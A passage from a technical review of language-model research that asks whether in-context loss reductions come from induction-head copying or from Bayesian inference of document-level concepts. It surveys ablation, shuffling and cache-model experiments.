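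That fits Olsson and colleagues' observation that models of all sizes go through the phase change in about the same window. The similar timing would be more surprising if concept inference caused the change, because larger models generally learn more from the same amount of text and would probably learn to recognize kinds of document sooner. However, there were so few snapshots of the large models that the phase change could have come somewhat earlier in them without anyone noticing.

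The constant in the formula doesn't fit every training setup. Hoogland and colleagues used 100 contexts of 1,024 tokens at each step. For that setup, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 1,400 steps, but they formed after 8,500. The two groups used different vocabularies and architectures, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect timing.

The effect of context length also depends on the task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that in a minimal copying task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with earlier work on recalling paired items. In a longer context, the head has to find the right place among more distracting ones, which slows learning. But in natural text,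 a longer context also contains more repeated pairs and provides more tokens per update, which seems to outweigh the difficulty.

Induction heads also need enough repetition in the training text to form. None formed on web text when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. Aoyama and colleagues then held the context length fixed and varied the share of contexts that contained a repeated pair. Less repetition made the heads weaker but didn't significantly delay them, and none formed when the share was 30%.

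For finer control, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the statistics of token pairs in web pages and set two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A that was followed by a different token B. *Reliability* is the share of these cases in which B follows again. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 0.3, but not if it was 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9, although this produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, where they did form. Whether induction heads form therefore depends mainly on how often copying B would be right when A repeats.

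These experiments explain when the heads emerge in training, but not directly when loss starts to fall along a document, because emergence was measured on random tokens. They suggest separating the two explanations by training a model that gets no reward for copying and measuring how much of the token-loss difference remains.

### Learning to combine layers

Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads and the improvement in loss might appear together because something else enables both. Their example is the model learning to combine layers, which lets a head in a later layer use what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. Induction heads need this ability, and concept inference might too, for instance if the first layer has to recognize phrases before the second can use them as evidence about the topic. Induction heads and concept inference would then start to improve at the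 same time, and ablating the induction heads would remove only part of the improvement in loss.

In small models, the evidence is mostly against a common cause of this kind. The one-layer model with smeared keys had no second layer of heads to combine with the first, but it still went through the phase change. In the attention-only models, ablations showed that induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference, so another mechanism that became available at the same time could explain little of it.

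The order of events in the model of Hoogland and colleagues also fits this explanation poorly. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream between steps 900 and 6,500. At that stage, no measured change in attention patterns or predictions showed that the circuit was forming, and the token-loss difference didn't rise markedly until after step 8,500. If concept inference needed only the ability to combine layers, some of the improvement should have come earlier. But the early connections may have been too weak to be useful, so the delay isn't decisive evidence against the explanation.

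Basic concept inference doesn't require two layers of attention. The one-layer transformers of Piotrowski and colleagues approximated a posterior by adding up evidence from individual tokens, and a one-layer language model could similarly detect that a text contains many German words or many words about fishing. One-layer language models could have learned this at any point in training, but their token-loss difference stayed small. Counting typical words therefore seems to improve predictions only slightly after token 50, as the earlier arithmetic for coarse properties suggested. Inference that depends on word order or on combinations of clues could still need more layers.

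In large models, a common cause remains possible, and Olsson and colleagues consider it the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis. These models have room for many kinds of heads that combine layers. If they all form during the phase change, the ones that don't copy could together contribute more than induction heads do.

### Concept inference that is learned suddenly

Networks can also abruptly learn to infer a hidden property. Hoogland and colleagues showed this with a second transformer, which had about 50,000 parameters and was trained on a regression task. For every context, they drew a hidden list of four numbers, $\mathbf{t}$. They gave the network up to eight examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and an output $y$ equal to $\mathbf{t}^\top x$ plus noise. To predict the next output, the network had to work out $\mathbf{t}$ from the earlier examples. The inputs were random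 real numbers and almost never repeated, so copying an earlier output would not have helped. The hidden list is the simplest form of latent concept, which stays fixed throughout the context and determines every output.

For the first 1,000 steps, the network learned to ignore the context and predict zero, which is the best guess without any information about $\mathbf{t}$. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and most of the change came in the first half of that stage. The transition therefore took up a few percent of the 500,000-step run, and the boundary between the two stages was clearly visible in the loss. This shows that a plateau followed by rapid improvement can occur in tasks other than copying.

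One plausible reason for such plateaus is that using context requires several components, none of which lowers the loss by itself. Gathering evidence doesn't help until a later component uses it, and that component can't help until the evidence is available. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in the same way.

Experiments suggest that when a network can use the context in both simple and complicated ways, it learns the simple ways first. In the labeling task of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), each context contained two of five possible labels, one of them correct. The network first learned to choose at random between those two labels, which alone lowers the loss from $\ln 5$ (1.61 nats) to $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats). A sudden second drop came when induction heads formed and picked out the correct label. Aoyama and colleagues describe a similar order in work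 by Edelman and colleagues (2024) on short artificial alphabets. Those networks first gave every symbol equal probability, then predicted symbols in proportion to how often each had appeared in the context, and only later took into account which symbol had followed which.

If language models learn in the same order, they would learn to recognize the general character of a text before they learn to copy from it. This could explain the difference of up to 0.15 nats before the phase change, but not the jump to 0.4.

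For concept inference to cause the jump, models of every size would have to learn it suddenly, in the same window as induction heads. The improvement would also have to remain when those heads are removed, and in small attention-only models it doesn't. The effect of smeared keys is also hard to explain this way. Smeared keys give a head information about the token before each position, which copying needs, but they don't obviously help it weigh evidence about a document's topic or style. The German neuron gives only limited support, because it appeared within a short stretch of training but the model came to depend on it gradually.

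Most of this evidence comes from small models. It would also need a different interpretation if induction heads themselves carried out part of the inference, because removing the heads would then remove both mechanisms.

### Subtracting one falling loss from another

The losses at tokens 50 and 500 both fall during training, and changes in the token-loss difference show only which is falling faster. The difference can rise because the model has got better at using long contexts, or because it has stopped improving at token 50 while the loss at token 500 keeps falling as before. A sudden rise might therefore reflect the choice of measure more than a change in the model.

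If the jump were an artifact of subtracting the loss at two particular token positions, it should disappear or move when researchers use other positions, and measurements that don't involve subtraction should show nothing unusual. Olsson and colleagues plotted how fast the loss was falling at every position in the context, and the improvement after the phase change extended over the whole range beyond token 50. The bump in the training loss, the changes on individual words and the rise in prefix-matching scores don't depend on subtracting two positions. The jump isn't an effect of sparse measurement either, because the researchers had 200 evenly spaced snapshots for the small models, about 40 of them between 1 and 3 billion tokens.

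Subtraction can also make a damaged model appear to learn more from context. When Olsson and colleagues ablated heads other than induction heads, the token-loss difference usually went up. They think this is because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. Damaging the general knowledge makes early tokens harder to predict, but later in the document the earlier text can make up for it. The difference then grows even though the model's predictions are worse overall.

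A gradual improvement in concept inference could also produce a large temporary difference. In the earlier example of a German text, each token supplies 0.5 nats of evidence. Suppose that early in training the model gives this evidence only a small fraction of its proper weight. The table shows values calculated from this example, not measurements.

| Weight given to the evidence | Excess loss after 50 tokens (nats) | Excess loss after 500 tokens (nats) | Difference (nats) |
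|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a weight of 0.02, the model recognizes the language by token 500 but not by token 50, which creates a token-loss difference of almost 0.4 nats. As the model learns to weigh the evidence properly, it recognizes the language well before token 50, and the difference disappears again. So gradual learning about a single property should make the difference rise and then fall.

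The measured difference rises and then stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, in a two-layer model as well as in one with 13 billion parameters. Many properties, some coarser than others, could produce this pattern if each contributed while the model was still slow to identify it and others replaced it later, but their contributions would have to balance closely. Copying doesn't fully explain the constancy either. The loss at token 50 keeps falling after the phase change, so a further reduction of 0.4 nats later in the text should become harder to achieve. Olsson and colleagues call it a mystery that the models' growing ability to use context offsets this difficulty so exactly.

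## When copying is itself a form of Bayesian inference

Induction heads, which are parts of a transformer, can carry out Bayesian inference. A model does Bayesian inference when it computes the predictions that follow from a prior and the text so far, whatever mechanism it uses. For one simple kind of text, a well-adjusted induction head gives the same predictions as Bayes' rule.

### The case where they coincide

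Suppose each document has its own table of how likely every token is to follow every other token, and nothing else shapes the text. The latent concept is then the whole table. Take the row for a token A, and let $P_B$ be the probability that B comes next. The prior has to describe how this row varies from document to document. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which gives the row a density proportional to

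$$\prod_B P_B^{\,w_B-1}$$

The prior weights $w_B$ are positive numbers, and $W$ is their total. Before any text, the best estimate of $P_B$ is $w_B/W$.

Now suppose some token has followed A on $N_A$ occasions so far, and on $c_{AB}$ of them it was B. Given the row, the probability of these observations is $\prod_B P_B^{\,c_{AB}}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which adds each count to the matching exponent. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with weights $w_B + c_{AB}$, and the best prediction is

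$$p(B \mid A, \text{text}) = \frac{c_{AB}+w_B}{N_A+W}$$

This is the earlier mixture formula with a continuous range of tables instead of a list of concepts. The prior weights act like imaginary sightings from before the document began. Rearranging the prediction shows where copying comes in:

$$\frac{N_A}{N_A+W}\cdot\frac{c_{AB}}{N_A} \;+\; \frac{W}{N_A+W}\cdot\frac{w_B}{W}$$

The fraction $c_{AB}/N_A$ is the share of A's earlier occurrences that were followed by B. An induction head computes it if it divides its attention equally among all the tokens that came after A. The fraction $w_B/W$ represents general knowledge of the language, which doesn't depend on the document. Each time A recurs, the ideal prediction shifts further from general knowledge to copying, and $W$ determines how fast.

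In this example, B follows A 0.1% of the time in an average document. The table shows the ideal probability that B will follow the next A if A has already occurred several times in the current document and B followed it every time.

| Earlier sightings of A B | Weak prior ($W = 0.5$) | Strong prior ($W = 1{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

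With the weak prior, one sighting justifies copying. If B comes next, that sighting lowers the loss by 6.5 nats, compared with 0.7 nats under the strong prior. A weak prior suits a token like "Albert", which is usually followed by the same word throughout a document but by different words in different documents. A strong prior suits "of", since the words that follow it are much the same in every document.

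After a single sighting, the probability that B follows again is about $1/(1+W)$. In the sparsely repeating text of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads needed a reliability of 0.3, which corresponds to a $W$ of about 2.3. Copying can thus be worth learning even if it is wrong more often than right, because 30% is far above the probability that general knowledge would give most tokens. An ideal predictor would also use a 20% chance, so the threshold must come from how networks learn, not from Bayes' rule.

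A table of this kind also has enough unknowns to produce a drop of 0.4 nats after token 50. We estimated earlier that this drop requires 44 continuous properties, and a table for a realistic vocabulary contains many millions of probabilities.

### Transformers that learn to count pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on text of this kind. Each sequence was a Markov chain with its own random table of transition probabilities, so the next symbol depended only on the current one. Most experiments used two or three symbols. All the prior weights were 1, so with $k$ symbols the ideal prediction is $(c_{AB}+1)/(N_A+k)$, apart from a small correction for the first symbol that matters less as the sequence grows.

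Edelman and colleagues illustrate what a transformer might learn with the sequence 1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2. A reader predicting the next symbol could ignore the sequence, count how often each symbol has occurred (the unigram strategy), or count only the symbols that followed earlier 2s (the bigram strategy). The bigram row below includes the prior weights.

| Strategy | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
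|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unigram | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Bigram | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The next symbol was in fact 0. In this instance the unigram strategy did worse than ignoring the text, though on average it helps.

The transformers learned these strategies in order. The loss fell quickly as they reached the unigram strategy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped quickly again, almost to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the KL divergence from the bigram strategy fell at the same time. By then the two layers had formed an induction head that attended to every symbol that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it estimates probabilities instead of repeating a token. One-layer transformers never showed this second drop.

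That drop was a sudden improvement in Bayesian inference, and induction heads produced it. The phase change in language models is therefore evidence against the idea that inferring a few coarse properties caused it, but not against Bayesian inference in this broader sense.

The unigram strategy also seems to have delayed the induction head. When Edelman and colleagues used only chains in which all symbols were equally common in the long run, counting symbols was useless, and the transformer formed an induction head without the long plateau. When they added sequences in which only the symbol frequencies mattered, the head formed later. If language models behave similarly, learning to use a document's word frequencies could slow the formation of induction heads.

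*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that these experiments assume unlimited data and don't examine how the model handles a different prior. The objection about the prior is only partly fair, because transformers trained only on chains whose symbols were equally common still predicted the full range of chains quite well. The objection about data matters more, because a transformer that never sees the same table twice has to learn each one from the context. If it saw a small set of tables many times, it could learn the set and infer which table generated the sequence, as the transformers trained on GINC apparently did with their five concepts.

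### Matching longer sequences

Most text doesn't follow a table of pairs, so counting pairs can only approximate the ideal prediction. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers on artificial languages with more structure. Each language was generated by a random automaton, a machine that moves among 4 to 12 hidden states and produces a symbol with each move. The transformers read 10 to 20 strings from one language and had to predict every symbol. None of the test languages had appeared in training.

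The automaton is the latent concept here. An ideal predictor would weigh all the automata that could have generated the strings, but no general method is known for doing this efficiently. Akyürek and colleagues found that an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer used a simpler method. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, so together they let later layers see the last two tokens. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the same pair. They call this an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches a longer sequence. The head did not seem to favor tokens that the automaton had produced from the same hidden state, which one might expect it to do if the model had inferred the automaton.

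They also used total variation distance to compare a 12-layer transformer's predictions with those of other methods. This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap.

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| A small network that sees only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples | 0.16 |
| Counts of triples | 0.21 |
| An algorithm that fits an automaton to the strings | 0.31 |
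| The true probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's behavior resembled counting more than inference of the automaton. But the comparison covers only the first 100 tokens, too few for any predictor to identify the language with certainty. Probes were also more accurate on transformers than on other architectures at detecting whether two positions shared a hidden state, so the transformers' activations contained some information about the automaton.

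LSTMs did poorly on these new languages, although they had beaten transformers on GINC. The two experiments differ in many ways, but we would expect this reversal if LSTMs are good at recognizing familiar sources and transformers are better at learning unfamiliar ones by matching and counting.

N-gram heads also help with natural text. Akyürek and colleagues built them into a transformer with 340 million parameters and trained it on 7 billion tokens. Its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, was 15.82, compared with 16.96 for a standard transformer, which could already form ordinary induction heads. This is an improvement of 0.07 nats per token, averaged over all positions, so it doesn't show how much the token-loss difference changed.

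### Caches of recent words

Speech-recognition researchers were already using something between topic inference and induction around 1990. A cache language model raises the probability of recently used words without matching the words that came before them:

$$p(w) = \lambda\,\frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ in the last } K \text{ words}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{trigram}}(w)$$

$p_{\text{trigram}}$ comes from a fixed model that predicts each word from the previous two, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the cache. The formula mixes the unigram strategy with general knowledge of the language. It is also close to the Bayesian prediction if each document has its own word frequencies, drawn from a Dirichlet prior.

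After one mention of "trout" in an article about river fishing, a cache raises the probability of "trout", while topic inference also raises the probability of "salmon". An induction head is more selective than a cache. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" mainly after another "Mrs", while a cache raises it throughout the later text.

*A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* describes caches that match the preceding words, using a trigram model built from the current document alone. An n-gram head does the same thing using attention instead of explicit counts. One version also weights the cache differently depending on whether the preceding words have occurred before, much as the factor $N_A/(N_A+W)$ does in the ideal prediction.

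Two groups in the 1990s compared caches with topic mixtures, which combine separate trigram models for different topics. In *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, Clarkson and Robinson used the British National Corpus, a varied collection of 100 million words. They divided the training texts into 30 clusters and regularly refitted each cluster's weight to the text so far. In *Modeling Long Distance Dependence in Language*, Iyer and Ostendorf used business news and five topics. The table gives perplexities and, in brackets, the reduction in loss in nats per word.

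| Test text | Trigram model | With topics | With cache | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 165.5 | 126.8 (0.27) | 141.8 (0.16) | 115.9 (0.36) |
| Business news, development set | 211 | 165 (0.25) | 171 (0.21) | 141 (0.40) |
| Business news, evaluation set | 210 | 175 (0.18) | 175 (0.18) | 145 (0.37) |

Topics and caches overlapped surprisingly little. On the British National Corpus, their separate gains add up to about 0.42 nats, and the combined model gained 0.36. On the business news evaluation set, combining them lost none of the separate gains. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate topics from single repeated words, though, because Iyer and Ostendorf's cache also counted word pairs and triples.

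These gains are relative to a model that uses only two earlier words, so they don't show how a transformer's token-loss difference divides between topic and repetition. They are also averages over whole texts. Iyer and Ostendorf restarted their topic mixture with every sentence, so its gain didn't depend on earlier sentences. They had tried carrying the topic weights forward, but initial experiments showed no significant improvement. This fits the view that a reader identifies a coarse topic within a sentence or so, well before token 50.

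Finer topics may take longer to infer. *Dynamic Nonlocal Language Modeling via Hierarchical Topic-Based Adaptation* reports that a model with a hierarchy of topics did worse when it used less of the preceding text. The model's perplexity was 10.5% lower than a bigram model's overall, and 33.5% lower on the 34% of the data that the topic model was meant to help with. For the rest of the vocabulary, the two models were identical. Topic inference can therefore improve predictions of some words a lot and leave most unchanged, which makes it harder to recognize from the pattern of improvements.

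Caches remained useful when neural networks replaced trigram models. In *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016), a cache of 2,000 words lowered an LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 99.3 to 68.9, which reduced its loss by 0.37 nats per word. On WikiText-103, where the LSTM was already much better, perplexity fell from 48.7 to 40.8, a reduction of 0.18 nats per word.

### A hidden grid that copying can explain

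Copying and inference are just as hard to tell apart in a model's activations. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They gave language models long random walks in which each word was a neighbor of the one before it. As a walk went on, predictions improved and the activations for the 16 words came to form a recognizable grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the models reorganize their representations to match the hidden grid, and that this allows them to predict the next word. If so, the models are inferring a latent concept behind the whole context.

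The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Any word that has followed "apple" must be one of its neighbors, so a model can predict valid steps by copying earlier word pairs. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy, measured as the total probability given to valid next words, reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. They then set the output of selected attention heads to zero.

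| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Removing the 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the grid in the activations remained, so a model can contain the grid and still predict badly. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid. These heads record the previous word, which in a random walk is always a neighbor of the current one. To test whether combining neighbors is enough to produce a grid, the researchers gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbors' vectors. A grid appeared after this single step.

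The researchers acknowledge gaps in the explanation. Previous-token heads are active from the beginning, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Accuracy also kept rising with context when the main induction heads were absent. Even an accuracy of 0.40 is about twice what a model would score if it knew only which 16 words were in use, so either the remaining heads still copy or something else helps.

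One way to separate the explanations is to test reversed pairs. If "apple bird" has occurred but "bird apple" has not, a model that had inferred the grid could predict "apple" after "bird", but a simple induction head could not. Higher probability for reversed pairs the first time they occur would be evidence that the model uses the grid.

### Heads that work out what to copy

In other text, the model has to infer a context before it can copy. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences built from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". Here "c" comes before "a" in the second chunk and before "b" in the third. An ordinary induction head would attend to both followers, so the model has to work out which chunk it is in.

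Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict such sequences. Some induction heads in later layers gradually came to attend to the follower from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers did not. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models predicted no better than chance and the largest got much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

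They then looked for the source of the information about context. A probe could predict from the output of several heads, with over 90% accuracy, whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. One of these heads was a previous-token head. When they removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick those from the right context.

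Another prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and later returns to the Alamo before the word "San". On this prompt, a late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally.

These results show that some inference about context lowers the loss only through copying. Removing the induction heads also removes the benefit of that inference, so a researcher using ablation would attribute the whole improvement to copying. But the contexts in this experiment were short runs of tokens, and Saanum and colleagues suggest that some of these heads help match longer sequences. The results therefore don't show that induction heads rely on a document-wide concept such as topic or style.

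### A Bayesian model can fit without revealing the mechanism

A Bayesian formula can predict a transformer's behavior very closely without information about its heads or neurons. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sets of related tasks and compared them with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor, $M$, infers which training task the current one is. The generalizing predictor, $G$, allows for any task from the wider range that the training tasks came from. Xie and colleagues' theory describes a memorizing predictor, and the pair-counting rule is a generalizing one.

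They modeled the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two, with weights that change during training:

$$\ln\frac{p(M)}{p(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term penalizes that predictor for its greater complexity. Early in training the penalty outweighs the difference in loss and the transformer generalizes, but with more training it can shift to memorizing. More training tasks delay the shift because there is more to memorize.

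Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ had to be fitted to the transformers' predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of task:

- drawing balls from an urn with unknown proportions of each type, where it ranked predictions almost as the transformers did (a mean rank correlation of 0.97)
- linear regression, where the mean $R^2$ was 0.97
- labeling items, where it agreed with the transformers 92% of the time on average.

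The three tasks call for different operations. In the urn task, a network can count. In the labeling task, the context contains a similar item with the right label, which the network can find and copy. In regression, as in the task of Hoogland and colleagues, there is nothing useful to copy. The same formula fitted all three tasks, so we can't tell from a close fit which operation a network uses. Wurgaft and colleagues treat accounts of mechanism, such as induction heads, as answering a different question from theirs.

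They also argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. A predictor that generalizes beyond its training tasks is optimal when tasks can come from a wider range, but not when the training tasks are the only possible ones. With enough freedom to choose the prior, a Bayesian description can fit many ways of using context, including copying.

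### A narrower question

There is therefore no clear answer to whether Bayesian inference or copying makes loss drop over a document. We can still ask how much of this drop comes from document-wide concepts and how much from token sequences specific to the document. This is testable because a text can provide one without the other. Another article on the same subject may share few phrases with the current one, and a repeated string of random tokens has no subject. Single words that recur in new contexts, which a cache would help predict, fall between the two, so researchers have to decide in advance how to classify them.

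## Experiments that shuffle or replace the earlier text

Researchers can separate the effects of topic and repetition by changing the text that a model reads. For example, they can shuffle the words in the distant part of a biography of Einstein and leave the recent part alone. This breaks up almost all pairs such as "Albert Einstein", so an induction head has little to match, but the words still show that the text is in English and about a physicist. Shuffling the distant text should therefore harm predictions nearly as much as deleting it if the loss falls along a document because of copying, but should do little harm if the loss falls because of concept inference.

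Repeated random tokens are the opposite case, because they have no topic and a model can predict the second copy only by copying the first. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with real text in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, pasting a copy of the target passage earlier in the context. Two long-context transformers predicted the passage very well if the copy lay within the previous 512 tokens, but gained nothing from a copy more than 2,000 tokens back. Tests like this show that a model can copy, but shuffling ordinary text is more informative about how often copying helps in ordinary documents, which these tests don't measure.

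*Learning from Context* (2026) illustrates the method with the sentence "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always sees "put it in the" and gives "oven" a probability of 20% when the earlier words are intact, 10% when they are shuffled and 5% when they are missing. Including the earlier words in shuffled order then improves the prediction by 0.69 nats, and restoring their order improves it by another 0.69. The model can't have copied "oven", which hasn't appeared before, but shuffling still lowers its probability. This is a difficulty for the method, because word order also carries meaning, and so shuffling doesn't always make predictions worse by disrupting copying.

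### Models retrained on altered text

O'Connor and Andreas (2021) ran the most detailed shuffling experiments, in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* A text can contain information that no practical model can extract. For example, a scrambled code computed from a password may identify the password almost uniquely, but it won't help a language model predict the password. O'Connor and Andreas therefore measured usable information, which is how much the loss falls when the best model of a given kind can see the text.

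To find out how much of this an alteration destroys, they compared three models trained from scratch. One saw 512 extra tokens of earlier text, another saw the same tokens after the alteration, and a third saw none of them. The share of usable information that the alteration removes is

$$\frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where each $L$ is a model's average loss on new text. A share of 0% means that the alteration did no harm, and 100% means that it was as bad as deleting the text.

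O'Connor and Andreas trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 103 million words of English Wikipedia and tested them at two distances. In the mid-range condition, up to 256 intact tokens separated the altered text from the token to predict. In the long-range condition, 256 to 512 tokens did. The table gives the long-range results for changes in word order. Its middle column is a rough calculation from how each shuffle works, not a measurement.

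| Change to the earlier text | Adjacent word pairs that survive | Usable information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the sentences | nearly all | 14% |
| Reorder groups of three words within each sentence | about two-thirds | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | about a quarter | 41% |
| Reorder groups of three words across the whole text | about two-thirds | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | about 4% | 55% |
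| Shuffle all the words | almost none | 84% |

The first and last rows match what we would expect from copying. Reordering sentences keeps almost every pair of adjacent words and does little harm, while shuffling all the words removes most of the benefit. The rows between them fit copying less well. Reordering groups of three words across the whole text preserves many more pairs than shuffling inside the groups, but it does more harm. Words seem to be more useful when they stay near their original neighbors, even if the exact pairs are gone. A strict induction head couldn't use this, though a model trained on shuffled text might learn to copy words that appeared near an earlier occurrence of the current one.

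Shuffling all the words removed only 41% of the earlier text's value in the mid-range condition, where the model had little intact text, but about five-sixths when the model had at least 256 intact tokens. Concept inference would produce this pattern, because the intact tokens would already have revealed the topic.

O'Connor and Andreas also deleted words. In their summary, they say that several drastic changes, including shuffling within sentences and keeping only the nouns, remove less than 15% of the usable information at both distances, but their detailed figures vary more. Shuffling within sentences removed 55% in the long range, as the table shows. Keeping only the nouns removed 20% in the mid-range, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. In the long range, several deletions, including the nouns-only one, slightly improved predictions. Deleting words can't add information, so they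 suspect that the shorter text reduced overfitting, meaning the models learned fewer accidental details of their training data.

Nouns-only text is a poor test of copying, however, because the remaining words keep their order. In O'Connor and Andreas's example, the names "Pierre Vinken" and "Elsevier N.V." remain intact after the deletion, and copying probably helps most with names like these.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on document-wide concepts, they replaced the 512 tokens with the 512 that came just before them in the source document. This removed 55% of the usable information in the mid-range and 69% in the long range. Both passages share the properties of the whole document, such as its language or style, so evidence about those properties should survive the replacement. Inferring them can therefore account for at most about 45% of the benefit in the mid-range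 and 31% in the long range. The true share is probably lower, because the older passage also contains names to copy. This limit does not apply to concepts that change within a document, such as the subject of a section.

All these percentages are shares of a small improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%. That is a drop in loss of about 0.04 nats, a tenth of the usual drop between tokens 50 and 500. A difference of five percentage points between two alterations would be only about 0.002 nats.

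### The objection to retraining

Olsson and colleagues accept that the importance of word order fits their hypothesis about induction heads, but they think the finding that keeping only nouns can improve the loss conflicts with it. They object that the loss improved only in models retrained on altered text, whereas they want to explain models trained on natural text. They add that the differences are small and that the loss can vary slightly between retraining runs.

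O'Connor and Andreas had good reason to retrain their models, because an ordinary model has rarely seen a list of nouns and may predict badly after one just because the input is strange. Retraining removes this problem. They also averaged two training runs for each result and report that the improvement from deleting words recurred across runs, which partly answers the objection about random variation. The objection about relevance is stronger, because a retrained model can learn strategies that an ordinary model doesn't have. Its loss therefore shows what information the altered text contains, but not how an ordinary model's loss falls.

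O'Connor and Andreas also tested a model they had not retrained on the altered text. It had been trained on normal text, with the first 512 tokens sometimes missing. Most alterations made its predictions substantially worse, including the deletions that had barely affected the retrained models. Reordering sentences still had a small effect. In the mid-range, the least harmful changes were shuffling words inside groups of three and reordering those groups within sentences.

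Olsson and colleagues consider these results consistent with induction heads. The harm from deletions and the small effect of reordering sentences do fit that explanation. But shuffling within groups of three destroys about three-quarters of the adjacent pairs, so its small effect is hard to explain if the model relies on exact pairs. Heads that tolerate approximate matches, or concept inference, would explain it better.

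### A boundary at about 50 tokens

Before this dispute, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, tested the effect of shuffling text on LSTMs already trained on news articles and on Wikipedia. Shuffling the words within a 20-token stretch mattered mainly for the most recent 20 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing the same words with unrelated text raised it. The LSTMs were therefore using the distant words but not their order. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the networks represent distant text only as a rough topic.

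They then looked at words that had last appeared more than 50 tokens back. Deleting all the distant text raised the perplexity of these words by 12%, or 0.11 nats, while deleting only the earlier occurrences of the word itself raised it by 2%, or 0.02 nats. For words that had appeared within the latest 50 tokens, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, and deleting the distant text raised it by about 3.5%. The LSTMs seem to have copied from nearby text but used distant text mainly for information about the subject.

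This is good evidence that a network can benefit from concept inference after token 50. It doesn't show that transformers benefit to the same extent, because LSTMs have no induction heads and are worse at copying from far back. Khandelwal and colleagues added a cache of recent words, which helped most with words that had appeared only in the distant text.

In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) found a similar boundary in transformers. They shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token context and measured the loss on the rest. Shuffling barely raised the loss on tokens more than 50 positions after the shuffled part. They suggest that the model may not use word order beyond this distance.

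They report no comparison with unrelated text, though, so the result doesn't show that the transformer was using the distant words for their topic. It may hardly have used them at all. They also trained a transformer on a collection of books, with attention heads that could look back only 64 tokens. Its loss was just 0.05 nats higher than with 512, even though its heads couldn't copy directly from more distant text. Information from that text could still reach later tokens by passing through several layers.

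### Shuffling text for newer models

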